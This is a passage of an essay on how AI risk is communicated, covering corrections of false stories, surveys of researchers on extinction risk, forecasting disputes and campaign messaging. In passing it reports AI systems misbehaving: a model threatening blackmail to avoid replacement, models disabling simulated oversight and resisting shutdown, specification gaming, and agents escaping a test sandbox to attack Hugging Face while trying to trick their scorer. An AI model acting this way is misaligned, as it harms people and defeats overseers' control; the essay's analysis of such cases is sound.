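Baum suggests that an inoculation can also explain why people spread the claim. His example is a theory that the psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it threatens his message that science brings progress. This is a guess about Pinker's motives, and including such guesses in a warning risks spreading another false claim.

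### Corrections that leave no gap

In the experiments about the fire, people kept blaming the chemicals partly because the correction left the fire unexplained. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave readers another explanation by mentioning evidence of arson, and those readers blamed the chemicals much less. A good correction therefore has to offer another explanation for whatever the false claim explained.

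Corrections work better than Baum feared. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections removed most of a false claim's influence, though a very small amount remained (a correlation of 0.05). Baum also worried about a "backfire effect", in which saying that a claim is false makes people remember the claim and forget that it's false. In a review published the same year, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that the effect is not robust, so there is little reason to avoid repeating a false claim once to correct it.

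It is less clear how long the effects of corrections last. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues found that fact-checks about Covid-19 reduced false beliefs in the US, Britain and Canada, but that this effect soon disappeared, even when people saw the fact-checks repeatedly.

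None of these experiments was about AI. Most were about health, climate or politics, and their results should apply best to claims that resemble the ones they tested, such as a false report of an event. The drone story is a claim of this kind. A correction might read:

The AI drone that killed its operator was part of a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described it at a conference in May 2023 and said it had happened in a simulation. He later admitted he "mis-spoke", and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. But the problem he was describing, that AI systems sometimes earn a high score in ways their makers didn't intend, is real. For example, one program that had to design a fast creature produced a very tall one that gained speed by falling over.

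The correction starts with what is true and explains where the story came from, so readers don't have to wonder why a colonel would tell it. The last four sentences keep readers from concluding that the problem was invented too. The correction doesn't accuse Hamilton of lying, since nobody has shown that he meant to deceive his audience. It also doesn't say that a drone could never attack its operator, because the evidence is only about whether one did.

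A reader could take the headline on Lead Stories' fact-check, "AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation", to mean that the Air Force ran the simulation and the operator survived. "Colonel's killer drone was a thought experiment" is shorter and avoids this misreading.

### Telling people what most experts think

Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, hoping this will change their minds about the climate and then about policy. Baum cites studies in which such messages raised belief in climate science across the political spectrum.

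Later research found that telling people about a scientific consensus changes their estimate of that consensus more than it changes their own beliefs. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments, most of them about climate change and genetically modified food. Hearing about a consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the facts by only 0.12. In 2024 a 27-country study of climate messages by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues found a similar pattern, and the messages didn't directly increase support for public action.

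So the technique helps only a little even when nearly all the experts agree. Baum thought experts agreed on rather little about AI, and that the first job was to build a consensus through research and discussion. He wanted one based on the best analysis, "not consensus for the sake of consensus".

### What AI researchers say about extinction

In the best-known survey, in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and several universities wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a fuller analysis, which also lists earlier surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues,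 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a larger survey from summer 2024.

| Survey | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | Median 5% |
| | | How likely is this to happen because people can't control AI? | Median 10% |
| | | How likely is AI to cause it within 100 years? | Median 5% |
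| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | How likely are the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task to be extremely bad, such as extinction? | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 5% | Could AI's decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4% to 8% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

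Researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, twice that of those asked the general question. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably made the difference, perhaps because the loss-of-control question gave people a definite scenario to imagine.

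Wording can matter far more than that. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that a researcher who meant a millionth of a per cent would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reason to think the researchers' 5% didn't mean "almost never", but it doesn't show that they had a precise figure in mind.

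Researchers also disagreed more than the median shows. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, and the mean answer to the general question was about 16% because some people gave very high figures. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad.

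AI Impacts surveyed researchers about the risk of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Newspapers simplified the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts says that it can't tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction and that the fraction may be low.

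A bigger worry is that researchers who were frightened of AI may have been more willing to reply. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on AI risk. Grace's defence is fairly strong. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received about $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about it.

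O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. They give it as 7.6%, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which is about the share who gave answers that went into the analysis.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a "corrective" to the attention that existential risk receives. It usefully shows that few researchers put the subject first, but it doesn't contradict the 5%. If you asked homeowners what worries them most about their house, few would say fire, and that wouldn't tell you how likely they think a fire is. Another 4% of the researchers named aligning or controlling AI, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. The surveys also had similar results on everyday dangers. In the 2023 survey, the spread of false information seriously concerned more researchers than any other scenario (86%), and misinformation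 was one of the most common answers in 2024.

The Inquirer's statement that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger" could still be true, because none of these questions asked about imminent danger. But the newspaper's readers would be unlikely to guess that a majority of researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at 5% or more.

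Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. In 2022 the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, according to Grace and colleagues. Field found that the AI experts who know least about safety research worry least. People who think the risk is serious can say that the best-informed people are the most worried, and sceptics can answer that people who choose to study a danger tend to believe in it.

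It also isn't clear that AI experts are good at forecasting AI. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture three years later. This is a reason not to put much weight on the exact numbers in their estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't mean those estimates were too low, since a powerful system isn't necessarily dangerous.

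Opinions may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions were different, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

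An honest message about expert opinion might read: "In 2023 most AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but their estimates varied enormously." This corrects the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and it could also calm people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave an average probability of 50.5% when asked a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Telling them the researchers' median might make them less afraid.

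### When a forecast is called misinformation

Fact-checkers could investigate the drone story, but they can't check a forecast the same way. Baum recognises this problem and separates claims that are already clearly false from those still unresolved.

Baum's example of a clearly false claim comes from Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that as far as he knew there were no projects to build AGI, partly because "the concept is barely coherent". Pinker was wrong about the projects, since a survey had already found 45 of them, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Baum also treats the remark about coherence as clearly false, because AGI has its own journal and professional society. This is much weaker evidence, because people can found a journal about a confused idea. Researchers still use definitions of AGI so different that one counts the chatbots of 2023 and another excludes the best systems of 2026. Pinker's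 complaint may be exaggerated, but it is an opinion about a concept, which a list of projects can't refute.

Baum's example of an unresolved claim is a dispute about whether testing would reveal that an AI is dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects such a system to reveal the danger while it is still weak. Baum writes that only one of them can be right about a given system, and that the other view "would qualify as misinformation".

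On that definition, every honest scientific dispute contains misinformation, but nobody yet knows which side is spreading it, so the word is not useful until the question is settled. Anyone who uses it earlier is claiming to know the answer and suggesting that the opponent belongs with people who say that vaccines cause autism. This lets them dismiss the opponent's arguments without answering them. A worried researcher could call LeCun's confidence misinformation, and an official who agrees with Trump could say the same of Coxon's thread. If a social network had a rule against misinformation about AI, whoever enforced it would be deciding which side was right.

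Baum is more careful than this objection might suggest. He tries not to take sides on open questions, asks for extra caution about calling claims false, and says that unresolved ones need research. But not all of his measures keep open questions separate from false claims. For example, he suggests that conference places and research money could make computer scientists more comfortable saying that superintelligence is possible, assuming that this is correct. Even if it is, once researchers know that an opinion brings grants, outsiders can learn much less from how many of them hold it, and critics such as Sacks would have better grounds for saying that donors had bought the consensus.

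People usually support forecasts with claims about the present, which fact-checkers can check. Suppose someone posts, "Experts agree that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and it has already killed a drone operator." A checker can say that the drone story is false and that experts don't agree. The claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast, so the most a checker can do is report how much researchers disagree about it and why.

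## Ways to make the disagreement clearer

People can clarify what they disagree about, even though fact-checkers cannot settle whether AI will escape human control. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the right remedy depends on the kind of disagreement.

| What the two sides disagree about | What may help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Translating each side's words for the other | Whether AGI has arrived |
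| Present facts | Collecting data | How long AI agents can work alone |
| Forecasts | Waiting for evidence, or gathering it sooner | Whether AI will do most office work by 2035 |
| Causes | Research, and tests on which the two sides expect different results | Whether a model resists shutdown because of how testers worded its task |
| Values | Bargaining, or presenting a proposal in terms of what the other side cares about | Whether people who lose their jobs to AI should get emergency help |

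These remedies come from research on negotiation and policy, and Koçak and colleagues didn't test them on the AI debate. They expect the remedies to help undecided onlookers more than the opponents. They also worry that disagreements about forecasts and causes could turn into conflicts of identity, which are much harder to resolve. Trump's "hoax" posts pushed the debate toward that kind of conflict.

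### Translating words

People can avoid a troublesome word, as Yudkowsky advised, or agree on what it means. Keller called in 2024 for "common, empirical, and objective terminology", and Pownall and Kanayama want laws and news reports to distinguish "risk" from "harm". Neither article offers evidence that a shared vocabulary reduces misunderstanding, and it is hard to get everyone to adopt one. Pownall and Kanayama complain that even the 2025 International AI Safety Report described a classification of harms as a classification of hazards, which are future threats.

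Defining a word for one document is easier than getting everyone to use it the same way. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. They note in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from AI models. Without the footnote, a European lawyer might have thought they meant risks like an engineered pandemic, when they meant risks like unemployment.

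### Event, date and condition

A probability is much more useful if it comes with an event, a date and any conditions. Otherwise, two people can both give a p(doom) of 6% and expect very different things.

Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study about whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts on forecasting AI but only 8% among superforecasters. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. (These must be the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%.) Adding this condition shows that they were doubtful partly because they didn't expect AI to become that good so soon. The date is less clear, because "the next few years" could mean two years or six.

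Another forecast in the same review is easier to check. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in a test called FrontierMath by 2027. Anyone can look up the score, but a forecast that AI will "soon be good at mathematics" doesn't specify a test, a score or a date.

Defining terms precisely doesn't necessarily bring people closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's careful definitions exposed a disagreement that a vaguer question would have hidden. The form of a question can also affect the answer. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, reports that the probabilities people gave depended on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons. Anyone who quotes a survey figure should therefore quote the question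 too.

### A text by both sides

Two widely read forecasts came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes how AI might automate AI research and then rapidly become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

At first the two teams held several debates. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, argued against six of the other team's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

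Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can therefore do almost everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. The titles of their original essays made their views sound further apart.

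| Subject | What they agree on | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | AI may beat experts on most current tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this tells us about real jobs |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether such faults will probably disappear within ten years |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether to expect it in the early 2030s or not for a long time |
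| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
| AI that improves AI | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to superintelligence or get stuck for lack of real-world data |

They also agree that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check their systems, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of anything like nuclear weapons.

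The statement makes the dispute much clearer, but some of the agreement depends on weak wording. Two people can both call something "possible" when one thinks it has a 10% chance and the other 90%. Even with a shared definition, Narayanan and Kapoor still differ in thinking that strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system, so they don't believe anyone could build it entirely in a laboratory.

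One of the shared forecasts already looks doubtful. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The forecast could still be right if mathematics isn't a science, or if a system isn't working independently when people choose the problem for it, but then the disagreement is again about definitions. The teams could have avoided this by naming a particular discovery. They said they were still working together on measurements that would show which team's forecast was coming true.

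### How official reviews describe disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about loss of control. Some think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. The review traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This explanation is much more informative than "experts disagree" alone, because a reader can see what evidence would matter.

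But the review doesn't estimate how many experts are on each side, and "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. A single percentage might also have been misleading, because surveys of researchers depend so much on wording and on who replies. It would have been better to give a range of survey results, along with the questions asked.

The review uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each comes with a historical comparison, such as passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off. The review calls all four plausible but doesn't say which is most likely. The first scenario already needs revising because it has progress halting after 2025, and METR's measurements show that progress continued rapidly in 2026.

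The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus. According to its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. This makes it possible for 40 people from very different countries to publish together, but it also hides who objected to what. The panel could publish dissenting opinions, as judges do. The joint statement by the two forecasting teams does this on a small scale by naming who believes what.

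### Testing causes and bargaining over values

The best way to test a causal claim is to find an experiment where the two sides expect different results. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained on a game where the coin was always in the same place. The agent reliably reached the coin, but it might have learned either to collect coins or to go to that spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

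A similar test could help with arguments about shutdown. If a model resists shutdown after testers tell it to finish its task at all costs, a sceptic will blame the instruction. The testers can repeat the experiment without the instruction, and if the model resists just as often, the sceptic needs another explanation. Nobody can test in this way whether good AI systems would defeat a rogue superintelligence, but people can test parts of that claim, such as whether one model notices when another is cheating.

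Disagreements about values need a different approach. Suppose one legislator mainly wants economic growth and another mainly wants to protect workers. They could agree to allow rapid automation and tax some of the profits to support people who lose their jobs, even if neither persuades the other about which goal matters more.

People can also support the same policy for different reasons, as the two forecasting teams do with audits. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that members of the public in focus groups, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, supported six policies, including a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents. This kind of agreement is easiest to reach on fairly mild policies, since a 20-year pause in AI development would be very hard to justify to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

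### Advice for reporters and video makers

Pownall and Kanayama ask journalists to distinguish "speculative risks" from "immediate harms". Readers need to know whether something has happened, but "speculative" also suggests that the evidence is weak, which is part of the disagreement. A reporter can avoid taking sides by writing that the danger "has not happened yet".

A report of an experiment should include what the testers told the system, what choices it had, how often it misbehaved and whether anyone was really at risk. Bengio and colleagues write that models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests after testers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". They define "deception" as behaviour that produces false beliefs in others, and say they aren't assuming the model is conscious. The UN panel writes in its summary that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories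 to avoid being shut down. It leaves out what the testers told the systems, so a reader can't judge how much the testers provoked the behaviour.

The conditions of a test can fit in the first paragraph of a news story. For example, a newspaper could describe the best-known blackmail test in one sentence that is still alarming: "In a test at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when the only alternative was to accept being replaced."

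Paid videos should tell viewers who sponsored them and who funds the sponsor. The influencers The Tech Oversight Project criticised had labelled their posts as advertisements but hadn't named Build American AI. The name alone wouldn't have told viewers much, because it sounds like a manufacturing campaign. A better label would be "Build American AI, a group tied to a super PAC funded by technology investors, paid for this video and suggested some of the wording." It should appear in the video itself, and videos paid for by ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute should carry an equivalent label. The FTC already asks for this kind of openness in product marketing. Viewers are entitled to know who is making an argument, even though disclosure may not change what they think of it.

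### Which messages people understand and believe

One proposal from 2017 was that people worried about AI should talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". "AI risk" made newcomers think of evil robots, whereas an accident involves no malice. Accidents can also range from a housekeeping robot cooking the cat to a global catastrophe. Sceptics and worried researchers could then agree that accidents were worth preventing and argue only about how large they might get.

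Critics pointed out that this agreement might be an illusion, because a researcher who promised to prevent AI accidents might be thinking only of self-driving cars. "Accident" also suggests a rare departure from how a system normally works, but many people fear a system that works exactly as designed. The word also excludes deliberate misuse. Someone suggested trying the term in the next survey of AI researchers, which would have been a better way to settle the matter than arguing.

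Engagious tested its wording in two rounds of "dial tests" in July and August 2026, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. It used separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, participants heard the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most hadn't known about it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

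A real event may well be more persuasive than a famous name. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not be the only reason the script did better. Engagious also doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the research. Participants found its optimistic script weak, but a real advocate of fast development might have written a better one.

A persuasive message can still mislead. Engagious summarises the break-in as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception", and many listeners will assume the model deceived people. But the investigation by METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The script also reminded participants of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction.

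Other tests have measured whether explanations make people more worried. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence that used the example of a young person who has to run a business. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. *Effective AI Outreach* puts the share at 79% by counting everyone who reported any increase. Both figures rely on participants' own reports of how much their concern had changed, and participants could easily have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for.

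The AI Impacts survey measured probability estimates instead and found much smaller effects. According to PulseAugur, arguments for AI risk raised people's estimates by 1.3% on average. When participants also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. A message that works well when tested alone may therefore be much less effective in a debate where someone answers it.

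### Saying the worst or holding back

People who think AI might kill everyone disagree about whether to say so. Yudkowsky and Soares put it in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Coxon complained that executives choose milder words for the press. One moral argument for bluntness is that people have a right to know if you believe their lives are in danger, and that talking about "challenges" instead misleads them about what you believe.

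The case for restraint is that the blunt message doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group. Jobs and children mobilised them most. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Online searches for "AI extinction" had also stayed very low despite years of warnings from famous scientists.

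Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, rather than what they understand or believe. Around 60% of people in various polls had said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so many may have believed the warning without acting on it. The paper also came out in November 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. The paper acknowledges that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and suggests that this was because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Engagious's results fit that explanation, since the danger became believable once there was a real incident to point to.

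None of this evidence shows whether bluntness costs a speaker credibility in the long run. Coxon's thread drew enormous attention but also accusations of a hoax. To test the long-run effect, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask whether they still trusted the speaker. Restraint can damage trust too. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for policies that also reduce the larger risks. But a parent who joined a campaign about chatbots and children might feel used on learning that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

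Part of the dispute goes away if people separate how bad an outcome is from how likely it is. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction exaggerates by saying "AI will kill us all" and hides their view by saying "AI raises concerns". Saying "I think there's a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050" is blunt but not exaggerated. The speaker can still spend most of a speech on jobs, as long as they don't soften their answer when someone asks about extinction.

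### A claim rewritten

Suppose a campaign group turns the Hugging Face story into this advertisement:

"An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked other companies and deceived people. Experts say there's a 10% chance that AGI will wipe us out. We must regulate AI now."

It doesn't explain that OpenAI was running a hacking test, or say what "AGI" means or when the catastrophe might happen. The 10% could be Evan Hubinger's personal estimate for the next decade, or the median answer to one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. "Regulate" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a ban. A clearer version might be:

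"In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how to trick the software scoring the test. We think more capable systems could do far more damage. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years, though answers varied enormously. We want a law that makes AI companies report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Our group campaigns for AI regulation and paid for this advertisement."

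This is about four times as long. If the group has only 15 seconds, it could drop the survey and keep the break-in, which is probably more persuasive. A sceptic might still doubt that more capable systems would do far more damage, or think the law would waste money, but could say so without having to ask what the advertisement meant.
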